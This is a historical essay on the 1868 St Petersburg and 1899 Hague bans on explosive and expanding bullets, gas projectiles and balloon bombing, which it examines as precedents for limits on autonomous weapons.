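# The St Petersburg Declaration and the 1899 Hague Declarations as Precedents for Banning AI Weapons

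## The 1868 St Petersburg ban on explosive bullets

Between 1868 and 1899 the leading military powers agreed to give up four new weapons. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned explosive bullets (small projectiles that detonate on impact). The Hague Declarations of 1899 banned expanding bullets (which flatten or open in the body without exploding), projectiles that spread poisonous gas, and explosives dropped from balloons. Each declaration was a short treaty that bound the states that joined it not to use one kind of weapon in war.

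People who debate limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, cite these four bans as early attempts to restrain new military technology by treaty. The bans had very different fates, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) uses historical contrasts like this to examine why some limits on weapons last while others collapse.

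### A bullet for ammunition wagons

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a rifle bullet with a small explosive charge inside. It exploded only against something hard, and the army wanted it solely so that marksmen could blow up ammunition wagons from a distance. In 1867 the Russians altered the design so that the bullet would also explode against something soft, such as a man or a horse. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, the Russian government did not want to use the new bullet or let a rival profit from it, and an international ban solved both problems.

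Russia had reason to think about its rivals, because Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria had all developed their own explosive bullets by then. The bullets fitted ordinary rifles, so an army could add firepower without buying new guns. Artillery had already moved from solid shot to exploding shells, and rifles looked likely to follow. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, a study for an organisation of European land-force commanders, adds that the Russians spoke during the negotiations of an arms race and its very high cost.

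Russia first tried to arrange a ban on explosive bullets by letter. In May 1868 it sent the other governments a circular proposing the ban, then a second one with a draft text. Prussia proposed widening the talks to other weapons, which could not be done by letter, so a third circular in July led to a meeting in St Petersburg in the autumn. Britain and France came on the understanding that they would discuss only explosive bullets. The British argued that nobody could foresee future weapons, so a general rule would have to be vague, and armies at war would accuse each other of breaking it. The Swedish delegation had similar doubts, saying that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science."

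The delegates also disagreed about how much to ban. Russia wanted to keep its original wagon bullet and outlaw only bullets sensitive enough to explode in flesh. The ban would then have depended on the sensitivity of a fuse, or on the discipline of selected soldiers who carried the special cartridges and had to fire them only at wagons in the middle of a battle. The conference banned both kinds. This ban was wider than necessary to prevent the injury to soldiers, but it was far simpler, and Scharre and Lamberth consider a clear line between the permitted and the forbidden essential to effective arms control.

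### The text

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, publishes the declaration in French, Russian and English. In its 2018 edition, *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, each version takes up only two or three small pages.

The preamble argues that civilisation should reduce the calamities of war as far as possible, and that a state's only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. It reasons that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve this. Arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that object, so their use is contrary to the laws of humanity. The original French for "disable" is *mettre hors de combat*, to put out of the fight, and the whole argument rests on this idea. Lawyers now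 use the terms "unnecessary suffering" and "superfluous injury" for harm beyond what is needed to put a soldier out of action.

A weapon can be horrible and still pass this test if what makes it horrible also helps weaken the enemy. An explosive shell that bursts among twenty men may disable several of them, so the explosion helps weaken the enemy. A rifle bullet hits one man, and the impact alone will normally put him out of the fight. If the bullet then explodes inside him, the explosion makes him much more likely to die without weakening the enemy any further.

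The weight limit turns this reasoning into a rule that a soldier can apply. The parties renounced any projectile under 400 grams that is "explosive or charged with fulminating or inflammable substances". According to *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), the limit was set at 400 grams because the smallest artillery shell of the time weighed that much. The ban therefore covered explosive rifle ammunition but not artillery shells. The declaration needed a limit of this kind because delegates had argued about whether the ban might cover rockets, early machine guns or even standard artillery shells. But weight was only a proxy for whether a projectile strikes one man or a group, and it would work only as long as armies had no explosive projectiles between rifle bullets and artillery shells in size.

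The parties gave up only "the employment" of these projectiles by their land and naval forces. They remained free to design, make, store and sell them. The treaty required no inspections or reports to verify compliance, so an army would learn of a breach from its own wounded or from captured cartridges. Scharre and Lamberth do not think every agreement needs a formal inspection system. They doubt that foreign disapproval restrains armies in the heat of war, and think that fear of the enemy answering in kind does. The parties wrote this principle, reciprocity, into the 1868 treaty.

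The declaration's general participation clause limits the ban in two ways. The ban applies only in a war between parties, and it lapses for everyone once a non-party joins either side. France and Prussia had both signed, so the ban bound them when they went to war in 1870. If Spain, which did not attend the conference, had entered that war, the ban would have lapsed between France and Prussia as well.

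The first part of the clause came up in the British parliament during the South African War. Hansard (1900), the record of its debates, shows that on 5 March a member, Mr Orr-Ewing, raised official reports that the Boers were firing explosive bullets. He asked whether the Transvaal had ever joined the declaration and, if not, whether the other signatories could protest. Arthur Balfour replied for the government that he did not know of the Transvaal having joined, and that the declaration made no provision for a protest. So Britain could not accuse the Boers of breaching the declaration, and under the same clause the declaration did not bar Britain from using explosive bullets against them.

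In the last clause, the parties reserved the right to reach a further understanding about "future improvements which science may effect" in weapons, to maintain the principles they had set down. The clause applies only when somebody draws up "a precise proposition", and it obliges nobody to draw one up or accept it, although it is sometimes read as a promise to meet again. Britain had firmly resisted any general rule about future weapons, so a stronger clause was probably unattainable. The clause did have a sequel in the three Hague declarations of 1899, which all refer to the St Petersburg Declaration in their preambles.

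Accounts of the declaration usually give it nineteen original parties, and sometimes describe them all as European. The number is right if one counts to the end of 1869, but the description is wrong. The list in *A look at the Declaration of St. Petersburg of 1868* (1993), which the ICRC published, has seventeen signatories:

- Austria-Hungary, Bavaria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Great Britain, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands
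- Persia, Portugal, Prussia with the North German Confederation, and Russia
- Sweden and Norway (as one), Switzerland, Turkey and Württemberg

Baden joined in January 1869 and Brazil in October. The names that Orr-Ewing read out in 1900 match the seventeen. Persia and Brazil were not European, and Turkey was only partly European. The United States did not take part. The lagen.nu entry now lists 36 parties.

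### Humanitarian motives and British interests

The usual account of the ban is humanitarian. The ICRC's *St. Petersburg Declaration*, an article for the 150th anniversary, is subtitled "Victory of humanity in war" and presents the ban as the first official renunciation of an inhumane weapon. It also credits the declaration with three principles of the modern law of war: armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, harm must be proportionate, and unnecessary suffering is forbidden. The declaration's text states the third explicitly. One can infer the first from the statement that a state may aim only at the enemy's military forces, but finding proportionality in the text requires more interpretation.

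The historian Scott Keefer, whose work Trobec draws on heavily, thinks this account leaves out what the governments wanted. Britain had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on better technology to make up for it, both against European rivals and in the empire. It fought the Prussian proposal because a general limit on new weapons would have hurt it more than anyone else. It accepted the ban on explosive bullets, but its delegate received authority to sign only after confirming that the ban would be reciprocal and would not apply in Central Asia. Britain could therefore go on using explosive bullets against any people whose rulers had not joined, which covered nearly all its colonial wars. Keefer compares the ban with the Geneva Convention of 1864, on the care of wounded soldiers, which had no explicit condition of this sort. He argues that if governments had really believed the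 injuries were excessive, they would have had no reason to allow them against outsiders. The result, in the words that Trobec quotes, was a rule made "without regard to the mass of humanity outside its protection".

Keefer is surely right about the scope of the ban, since the clause is in the text and the British instructions show that the British government cared about it. The inference from scope to motive is less secure. A government that sincerely disliked the bullet might still refuse to be the only side in a war without it, and the clause protects against that. Russia, which had proposed the ban, also wanted reciprocity. The ban did not divide Europe neatly from the rest of the world either, since it included Persia and Turkey, although peoples under colonial rule had no government that could join. Trobec also cites the legal scholar Emily Crawford, who accepts that self-interest and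 short-term aims probably drove the states in 1868 but holds that this does not lessen the declaration's force today. That seems fair, since the preamble later helped shape a general rule against unnecessary suffering in the Hague regulations on land war of 1899 and 1907.

### How new was the weapon?

Scholars often treat the 1868 ban as the first pre-emptive ban, or "ex ante regulation", meaning that states agreed to it before the weapon had seen wide use in war. The label needs some care because explosive bullets were already in use. Hunters had fired them at large game since the 1820s. Trobec reports that one designed by a British officer, Major Fosbery, had been in use since 1863, chiefly to find the range in steep mountain country, where distances are hard to judge. Fosbery also recommended using it against the enemy for its "strong moral effect". Explosive bullets were reportedly used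 in the American Civil War of 1861 to 1865 as well.

So explosive bullets were already in several arsenals and had probably wounded people, but no great power had made them standard infantry ammunition. The delegates stopped the weapon at an early stage of its spread, when they had a fair idea of what it did and how little they would lose by giving it up. This made their decision much easier than one about a weapon nobody had yet built.

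### How far armies kept to it

Belligerents accused each other of using explosive bullets in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and again in the Boer War of 1880–81. These accusations are poor evidence, since an ordinary bullet that breaks up on bone can leave a wound like that of an explosive bullet. There is little evidence that any army adopted bullets designed to explode in the body as regular ammunition. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck note that after the First World War the Allied commission on responsibility listed the use of explosive bullets as a war crime, so governments still took the rule seriously even though they had broken others during the war.

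Major General John Ardagh, the head of British military intelligence, said before the 1899 Hague conference that the ban had survived because explosive bullets had never become important to the way armies fought. Later events support his explanation, since armies adopted small explosive projectiles once they became useful, despite the 400-gram limit.

In the First World War armies introduced exploding bullets to shoot at aircraft. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules for air warfare that would have allowed the use of tracer (which burns so that the gunner can follow its path), incendiary and explosive rounds by or against aircraft. The jurists reasoned that an airman cannot change his ammunition according to whether his next target is another aircraft or troops on the ground (quoted in Ruys 2012, *The XM25 Individual Airburst Weapon System*). States never adopted the 1923 rules,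 but they behaved much as the jurists had proposed. Light armoured vehicles then created a demand for anti-materiel rounds, meant for equipment, that pierce the armour and explode or burn inside. From the Vietnam War onwards infantry also fired 40 mm grenades from launchers, and these are plainly intended for people.

Trobec observes that all these weapons appear to violate the declaration. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck reply that practice has modified the prohibition, because no one objected to the changes. The armies had in effect restored the distinction between bullets for use against wagons and bullets for use against men, which the conference rejected in 1868.

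Ruys argues that state practice now permits explosive ammunition in air warfare, anti-materiel rounds, and anti-personnel munitions that do not need to strike a body to go off. His test case is the XM25, a shoulder-fired weapon that the US Army began field-testing in 2010. A chip in each 25 mm round counts its turns in flight and detonates it at a set distance, so that it can burst above soldiers behind cover. The round almost certainly weighs less than the Declaration's limit of 400 grams. On his reading, the law still forbids outright only explosive infantry ammunition for use against a single enemy, which is close to the reasoning behind the original limit but without the weight threshold. Trobec reaches a similar conclusion through physics, arguing that an ordinary bullet wounds with the energy that propelled it, while an explosive bullet carries a second supply of energy that only adds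 injury when used against one person.

### The present rule and the 12.7 mm dispute

The ban is now also customary international law, which binds states because they follow its rules and accept them as law, whether or not they signed a treaty. Rule 78 of the ICRC's catalogue of such rules, drawn up by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, prohibits the anti-personnel use of "bullets which explode within the human body", in civil wars as well as wars between states. The rule has no 400-gram limit, and it has no general participation clause because a customary rule does not depend on a list of parties.

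The United States objected to this rule, partly on historical grounds. Ruys records that the ICRC study described the nineteen early parties as most of the states then in existence, and that American officials replied that the nineteen were fewer than half and included no African or East Asian state. The United States also had a more practical objection, which concerned a particular cartridge.

The Norwegian firm Nammo makes a 12.7 mm multipurpose round, the Raufoss round, that pierces armour, explodes and burns. It weighs about 43.5 grams, roughly a ninth of the 1868 limit. Armies buy it for use against light armour and vehicles, but it also fits sniper rifles, which are used against people. The ICRC fired it into blocks of glycerine soap, which stand in for human tissue, and concluded that the round would often detonate inside a body, and more often still if the person wore body armour.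 Critics objected that the tests used a material denser than flesh and a range of only 100 metres, much shorter than the round is meant for. W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, defended the round, arguing that a built-in delay in its fuse makes an explosion in soft tissue very unlikely and that the round is therefore an improvement on earlier ammunition of the type.

Rule 78 leaves open whether a bullet counts as explosive because of its design or because of its effect. If the test is design, the Raufoss round is lawful, since its makers intended it for use against vehicles and an occasional explosion in a body is an accident. William Boothby, a writer on weapons law whom Trobec follows here, prefers this test because it depends on why an army acquired the weapon. If the test is effect, a sniper who fires the round at a person may break the law whatever the makers intended. American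 officials feared that Rule 78 would outlaw the round altogether. Ruys thinks they misread the rule, and that it would leave the round lawful against vehicles and forbid only its use against people, if it does in fact explode in them.

In 2001 the ICRC took the matter to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which states now also discuss autonomous weapons. A report urged governments to suspend production and export of such bullets until they had been redesigned so that they could not explode in the body. The conference's final declaration only "took note" of the report and invited states to consider it and take appropriate action, and nothing further came of it. Yet the United States said that year that it saw no valid military need for a bullet designed to explode on impact with a human body. By Parks's account, the government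 experts who met to discuss the round shared that view and agreed with the ICRC that the 400-gram limit was obsolete. By the next review conference, in 2006, the ICRC had stopped proposing measures against the round. It still believed its test results, but it asked governments to confirm, even if they disputed those results, that nobody may use exploding bullets against people.

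## The 1899 ban on expanding bullets

The next bans came thirty-one years later, from a conference that Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had proposed in 1898 for a different purpose, to discuss limits on armaments. Germany and Austria-Hungary had just acquired quick-firing artillery, and Russia, which already spent about 4.4 per cent of its net national product on its forces, could hardly afford to match them. The Russian war minister first suggested a private deal with Austria-Hungary to postpone the expense. But Russia could not leave Austria-Hungary's ally Germany out of the negotiations, and the plan grew into a general peace conference.

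Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague in 1899. *The Hague Conventions and Arms Control* (2000) points out that their governments wanted to limit the cost of the arms race. The delegates failed to agree on limits to military budgets, troop numbers or new weapons in general, and adopted only three declarations banning particular weapons. They had meant to put all three bans in one document, perhaps a protocol to the St Petersburg Declaration, but separated them because Britain opposed two and would have refused a combined text.

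Expanding bullets were not on the Tsar's programme. The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised them at the first meeting of the military sub-commission, with British ammunition in mind.

### How the bullets worked

For most of the nineteenth century, bullets were plain soft lead, which flattens when it hits a body. At a conference in Brussels in 1874, Sweden proposed extending the 1868 ban to soft lead bullets. The Prussian delegate answered that most continental armies used them and that harder ones would cost too much. In the 1880s, France introduced a cartridge with smokeless powder, which fired a smaller bullet at a much higher speed. The new bullets needed a hard metal jacket to withstand the greater forces in the barrel. Trobec argues that the jacket made a ban possible, since armies now had a bullet that generally kept its shape.

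The jacket also changed the wound. A bullet does damage by giving up energy inside the body. A fully jacketed bullet travels some distance before it turns sideways, so it may pass right through and take much of its energy with it. Some people began to call such bullets "humanitarian". An expanding bullet widens on impact, gives up its energy early, and often stays in the body. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas 2026), an article in the ICRC's journal, quotes the medical reports of the time. One surgeon, Cuthbert Wallace, wrote in 1901 that the entry wound looked ordinary, but that a finger put into it often felt a ragged cavity with broken ends of bone sticking into it.

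British soldiers in India had the opposite complaint. Veterans of the Chitral campaign of 1895 said that the jacketed .303-inch bullet of their new rifle did not stop a determined attacker. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, then made a version whose jacket left the soft lead bare at the tip. Andrew's *Over a century of service* traces the later British patterns, the Marks III, IV and V, which had a hollow point instead. All of these bullets restored an effect that the old lead ones had always had. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth's *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* therefore finds little innovation in the dum-dum.

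The declaration forbids bullets that "expand or flatten easily" inside a person, for example those whose hard jacket leaves part of the core bare or has cuts in it. The ban is worded in terms of a bullet's effect, but the examples describe features that an officer can recognise by looking at the cartridge. Like the 1868 declaration, the 1899 declaration bans only use and has a general participation clause. A party may withdraw on a year's notice.

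The American delegate, Captain Crozier, wanted a general ban on bullets that cause excessive injury, because a ban on one design would be easy to evade. Other delegates replied that nobody could say what "excessive" meant, so belligerents would only accuse each other of breaches. Britain had argued much the same in 1868.

### Ardagh's case

Major General Ardagh, who spoke for Britain at the conference, began by attacking the evidence. Professor Paul von Bruns of Tübingen had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and reported terrible wounds, and the surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch had cited these results in appealing to the delegates for a ban. Ardagh objected that von Bruns had not used the dum-dum. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston had already identified the test bullets as soft-nosed Mausers made in Germany. This was a fair objection to the tests, but Keefer notes that Ardagh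 kept quiet about other British bullets, made in England, whose effects were much like those von Bruns had found.

Ardagh also argued that a "civilised" soldier hit by a small bullet would lie down and wait for the stretcher, but a "savage" would keep charging. In the version that the political scientist Benjamin Duerr quotes, "he cuts off your head" before anyone can explain to him that he is violating the decisions of the Hague Conference. Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, answered that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands said that small-calibre rifles could stop an attack.

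Both sides argued from the 1868 declaration. Supporters of the new ban extended its standard of unnecessary suffering to expanding bullets. Ardagh accepted the standard and said that the English public would never approve of a projectile that caused useless suffering, but he claimed that the extra injury from expanding bullets was useful because without it a wounded man went on fighting. The 1868 test allows this argument, but it depends on evidence about how wounded men behave, and Ardagh had little beyond soldiers' stories. The stories did not support his distinction between peoples either. Chas cites a British newspaper report from November 1899 that Boers, too, often failed to notice until long afterwards that a jacketed British bullet had hit them.

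The commission voted on 22 June. The Spectator, which took Ardagh's side, reported that he and Crozier were in a minority of two. The UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) lists fifteen signatories, among them France and Russia. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy joined in September 1900.

### Why Britain refused

The standard account, based on Ardagh's own explanation, is that Britain wanted the bullets for colonial wars. Keefer thinks this cannot be the main reason, because the ban applied only in wars between parties to the declaration. Britain's opponents in Sudan and on the Indian frontier were not parties, so Britain could have signed and kept using the bullets against them, as it had arranged to do with explosive bullets in 1868. He concludes that Britain was hiding its main reason, which was to use expanding bullets in a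 European war, possibly to break up cavalry or bayonet charges.

His best evidence is a memorandum that Ardagh wrote during the conference. Ardagh doubted whether the current English bullet was fully adequate "for even civilized warfare", and wrote that he would otherwise have accepted the ban, since it would not have covered "savage warfare". British production fits this reading. According to Hansard, the government told the House of Commons on 10 July 1899 that the Woolwich arsenal was making Mark IV bullets and had sent a supply to South Africa, where war with the Boers broke out that autumn.

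The memorandum deserves a good deal of weight because Ardagh wrote it for his own government. The argument from the participation clause is weaker by itself, because Britain may also have feared that a ban signed by most other powers would discredit the bullet everywhere, whatever the treaty said about non-parties. Keefer mentions this fear but treats it as secondary. The fear was realistic. Sir Edmond Elles, a British military delegate to the second Hague conference, wrote in 1907 that Britain had refused to sign but had then found it necessary to abolish the dum-dum and the Mark IV "in consequence of the Declaration".

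### Why the other powers wanted the ban

Historians also explain the vote by the interests of the majority. Few armies other than Britain's used expanding bullets, so most governments gave up little by agreeing to the ban, and it gave them a success at a conference that had produced little else. Russia had another reason to support it, because it had drawn up part of the agenda in the hope of isolating Britain. The Dutch delegate told Ardagh privately that his country's colonial army was happy with fully jacketed bullets, which could reach enemies behind stockades, though he may have said so only to win Britain over.

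These interests help to explain why the delegates picked out one bullet when artillery shells and machine guns were also becoming deadlier. Ogston made a similar complaint about rifles, arguing that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage and that every modern bullet was cruel. The British bullet was smaller than those of several states that condemned it.

Public anger also contributed to the ban. Abbenhuis and colleagues argue that the ban resulted largely from a media spectacle about British colonial warfare that centred on the wounds. In *Bullets That Do Not Kill* (2026), Abbenhuis describes how newspapers printed graphic pictures of dum-dum wounds while the British government ran its own publicity effort. The dum-dum was easy to contrast with the "humanitarian" jacketed bullet. According to *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, relations between the British and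 continental press were also poisonous that year, so readers abroad learned about the wounds from papers that were already hostile to Britain.

Chas concludes that moral objections and military interests both shaped the ban, and the record supports this. Even the moral objections had limits. Esmarch, whose appeal helped to start the debate, thought the bullets "perhaps, excusable" against "fanatical barbarians" and mainly wanted to keep them out of European wars. Chas also observes that defenders of the bullet often admitted how badly it wounded but called it a tragic necessity. Joshua Berry, an American military lawyer, similarly argued in 2010 that soldiers might need expanding bullets to stop suicide bombers.

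### Why Britain joined in 1907

Britain had largely given up expanding bullets by the time it joined the declaration. It went back to jacketed bullets during the Boer War of 1899–1902, although it had not signed the declaration and no treaty required the change. The *Daily Mail* praised the change, and hardly any British newspaper defended the dum-dum during the war. Hansard (1904) records a minister's answer that general manufacture of dum-dum ammunition in India had stopped in 1902 and that troops received the remaining stock only for practice.

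At the second Hague conference in 1907, Britain's Liberal government wanted a reputation as a supporter of arms control. Its military advisers recommended signing only if every state accepted the ban, because they feared meeting an enemy whose bullets had "high stopping efficiency" when Britain's did not. The government acceded anyway on 30 August. The United States again proposed a broader rule against bullets that cause needless injury, but the conference ruled the proposal out of order because it was not on the agenda.

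### The record in war

Both sides in the First World War accused each other of using dum-dums, and one accusation was correct. 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015) recounts that Germany complained that the British had issued a flat-nosed, unjacketed revolver bullet, and that the British army quickly withdrew it from the front. Other unjacketed revolver bullets stayed in service, though they were also likely to expand. Several armies short of modern rifles issued old ones with plain lead bullets, which also expanded, but governments accepted that the ban did not cover these bullets.

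Individual soldiers sometimes filed down the tips of their bullets or reversed them in the cartridge. These acts were breaches by individuals and are weak evidence of what their armies ordered. Germans falsely claimed that the British had designed their standard rifle bullet so that soldiers could break off its nose.

Many of the other accusations probably came from a change in the shape of legal bullets. From 1899, armies began to adopt pointed bullets, which fly better. A pointed bullet is heavier at the back and tends to turn tail-first unless its spin keeps it stable. In a body it loses that stability and often tumbles, which can do as much damage as a dum-dum or more. Most people did not know this in 1914, so they took the wounds for proof of illegal ammunition. Ardagh had predicted something similar in 1899, when he wrote that an inventor should be able to keep to the letter of the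 ban and still produce a severe enough wound. But armies adopted pointed bullets for their better flight and do not seem to have intended the worse wounds.

The British withdrawals are documented. The evidence that the ban has held in major wars since then is mostly the lack of well-supported reports that armies issued expanding rifle bullets as standard. This is reasonable evidence, because wartime enemies had strong reasons to publicize captured cartridges, but it cannot rule out smaller breaches or explain why armies did not use the bullets. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* attributes the lack of use to practical drawbacks, such as safety and the risk of malfunction, and denies that states regard the bullets as inherently inhumane. Britain's conduct in the Boer War and in 1914 suggests that stigma also influenced at least one army.

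### The law today and the American objection

Rule 77 of the ICRC's catalogue of customary international law forbids expanding bullets in both civil wars and wars between states. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes their use a war crime in wars between states, in words taken almost directly from the 1899 declaration. A review conference extended the crime to civil wars in 2010. The military manuals of Britain, Canada and Australia also condemn the bullets.

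The United States never joined the declaration and rejects the customary rule. Under its manual, expanding bullets, including hollow-points, are unlawful only if they are "calculated to cause superfluous injury", the test that applies to any weapon. The Defense and State Departments reaffirmed this position in a 2013 review. The manual cites Crozier's complaint that the 1899 conference condemned the British bullet without evidence, and it interprets the Rome Statute's war crime just as narrowly. On this view, a lawyer must judge each bullet by its purpose and effects. The 1899 declaration makes that judgment unnecessary, but it also forbids some bullets that might pass the test.

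### Police bullets

Expanding bullets became common outside war. Abbenhuis (2026) writes in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* that after 1899 hunters and police forces adopted them and most pistols fired them. The declaration does not prohibit these uses, since it applies only in war between its parties.

Police officers have practical reasons for using expanding bullets. They often fire at short range with bystanders close by, and a bullet that stays in the person it hits is less likely to ricochet or injure someone behind him. It is also more likely to stop an attacker at once. In 1898 two British doctors, Hamilton and Barker, used the first of these arguments to defend the dum-dum. They called it more merciful because it injured one man, while a jacketed bullet might pass through two or three and badly injure a fourth. The argument has less force in battle, where the people behind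 the target are usually enemy soldiers too.

The distinction is harder to apply when soldiers do police work. Finabel (2026), which published Trobec's study, reports that some state practice and legal writing since the turn of the century seem to allow armed forces to use expanding bullets in "police like" operations.

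## The 1899 bans on gas projectiles and on bombing from balloons

The other two declarations of 1899 dealt with weapons that hardly existed. No army had a working gas shell, and armies had used balloons only on a small scale. Delegates had known roughly what explosive and expanding bullets did when they banned them, but they had to guess what they were giving up by banning gas projectiles and bombing from balloons.

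### The gas declaration

According to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The words "sole object" presumably excluded ordinary explosive shells from the ban, although they also give off poisonous and sometimes deadly fumes. Heller's *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, a US Army history, describes German soldiers who died of carbon monoxide in their dugout during a French bombardment. The words "sole object" also exempted any gas shell that did something else as well, and the word "projectiles" left out every other way of releasing gas.

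The United States cast the only vote against the ban on gas projectiles. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that no gas shell was in practical use, so the delegates could not know whether it would decide battles or injure men more than necessary. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and that it made little sense to worry about choking soldiers with gas when a torpedo could drown several hundred sailors in a night. Secretary of State John Hay had instructed him not to restrict American inventors, since a new weapon might prove more humane than existing ones. Britain had promised to vote for the ban only if every state agreed, so the American refusal freed it from that promise, and it did not join until August 1907.

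Mahan's first objection is serious, because nobody could apply the 1868 test of unnecessary suffering to an untried shell. But if states waited, they would have to decide on a ban when some of them already had the weapon and wanted to keep it.

### From tear gas to chlorine

By 1914 the ban on gas projectiles bound nearly every state that was about to fight. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* shows that Germany, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and Belgium all ratified it in September 1900. Montenegro is a doubtful case because it appears there only as a successor state from 2006. If it was not a party when it entered the war in August 1914, its entry ended the ban for all the belligerents under the participation clause. Germany's later defence relied on the declaration's wording rather than on this clause.

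France was the first to try gas. Its army had developed a 26 mm grenade filled with tear gas to silence riflemen in concrete fortifications, and in 1912 French police used these grenades to catch a gang of bank robbers. French troops apparently tried them in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open and the army soon gave them up. The grenade contained only gas, so its sole purpose was to spread it. If tear gas counts as "deleterious" and a grenade as a projectile, the French grenade came closer to the wording of the ban than anything Germany used in the next eight months.

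German scientists first replaced some of the TNT in a 105 mm shrapnel shell with a chemical irritant, which also saved explosive. On 27 October 1914 the German army fired 3,000 of these shells at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, who never suspected a chemical attack. The General Staff then asked a research institute in Berlin for something more effective. According to Heller, its only guideline was that the weapon had to get around the Hague declaration. The result was a 15 cm howitzer shell containing seven pounds of xylyl bromide, another tear gas, and an explosive charge that threw out splinters, so spreading gas was not its sole object. On 31 January 1915 the Germans fired more than 18,000 of these shells at the Russians at Bolimów, where the cold kept the liquid from vaporising.

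The chemist Fritz Haber thought that shells could not deliver a high enough concentration of gas, and proposed releasing chlorine from commercial gas cylinders. By 10 March 1915 German troops had dug in 1,600 large and 4,130 small cylinders opposite the French lines near Ypres, in Belgium. They waited more than a month for the right wind, and on the evening of 22 April they released about 170 tons of chlorine. Two French divisions collapsed, leaving a gap more than four miles wide, and the gas injured or killed some 6,000 men. The German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had no reserves ready to exploit it.

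### The cylinder argument

France and Britain protested that the attack broke international law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only gas in projectiles, and that its troops had released this gas by hand. Scharre and Lamberth accept that the reply was technically correct, but find it less convincing because Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Their objection is weakened by Heller's description of both kinds of shell, which also scattered shrapnel or splinters and so stayed within the letter of the ban. The second shell does suggest that the German command took the declaration seriously enough to design a weapon that complied with its wording, but had no intention of respecting its purpose.

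The Allies had a stronger argument in the Hague regulations on land war. Article 23(a) forbids poison, and Article 23(e) forbids material that causes unnecessary suffering. Neither rule depends on how an army delivers the poison or material. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, the gas declaration only applied these older customary rules to one instrument. On this view, chlorine from a cylinder was illegal even though the declaration did not mention cylinders.

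Germany could have answered that if the ban on poison already covered gas, the states had no need of a separate declaration, and the United States could hardly have accepted the regulations while refusing the declaration. The rule against poison was also much older than industrial gas, and in 1899 governments may have thought of it as a rule about wells and poisoned blades. The case against the Ypres attack is still stronger, since chlorine gas is poison in any ordinary sense. But because the governments had also adopted a narrower rule on gas projectiles, Germany could argue about that rule instead.

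The argument soon stopped mattering. The British cabinet at first hesitated to retaliate with gas, because a wider gas war might favour Germany, which had a clear technical lead. It agreed after the British commander reported that having no gas would damage his troops' morale. At Loos in September 1915, the British released 150 tons of chlorine from 5,500 cylinders, and some of it drifted back into their own trenches. Before long both sides were firing gas from artillery and mortars, which the declaration plainly forbade. Under the participation clause, the ban lapsed altogether in April 1917, when the United States, which had never joined the declaration, entered the war.

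Scharre and Lamberth report that by the end of the First World War, the armies had developed 21 toxic agents and fired them in 66 million shells. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

Mahan had expected people to be able to judge gas once they had seen it work, but even then they could not agree. Its defenders cited British figures of 180,983 men gassed, of whom 6,062 died, and argued that a weapon that killed 3.3 per cent of its casualties was humane. Opponents pointed to the suffering of individual victims and to the civilians the clouds had reached. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of these debates, adds that the official figures left out whole categories of victims and that nobody yet had statistics on long-term effects.

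### The treaties that followed

The collapse of the 1899 ban nearly persuaded governments that they could not ban gas at all. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts concluded that states could not restrict research into new gases or the manufacture of gases with peacetime uses. They thought the only practicable limit was to forbid the use of gas against cities and other large groups of civilians, which would have left it lawful against soldiers.

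The American delegation overruled its own experts, citing public opinion at home. One of its members, Elihu Root, proposed a complete ban on the use of gas, and the conference adopted it. He took the wording from the Versailles Treaty of 1919, which had already forbidden gas to Germany. The new treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but the states that met in Geneva in 1925 put the same ban into a new protocol and extended it to bacteriological weapons.

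The new wording covered "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It would have applied to both the cylinders and the German splinter shells, because it did not mention projectiles or a sole object. The protocol took effect in February 1928 and has 146 parties, according to the treaty summary *Geneva Protocol*. It prohibited only the use of gas, so states could go on making and storing it. Many states also declared on joining that they would stop observing the ban if an enemy used gas first.

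All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War began. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They hardly used any of it in battle, although Germany murdered people with poison gas in the Holocaust. Japan used gas against China, which had none. A few incidents of gas use in Poland may have been accidental or unauthorised.

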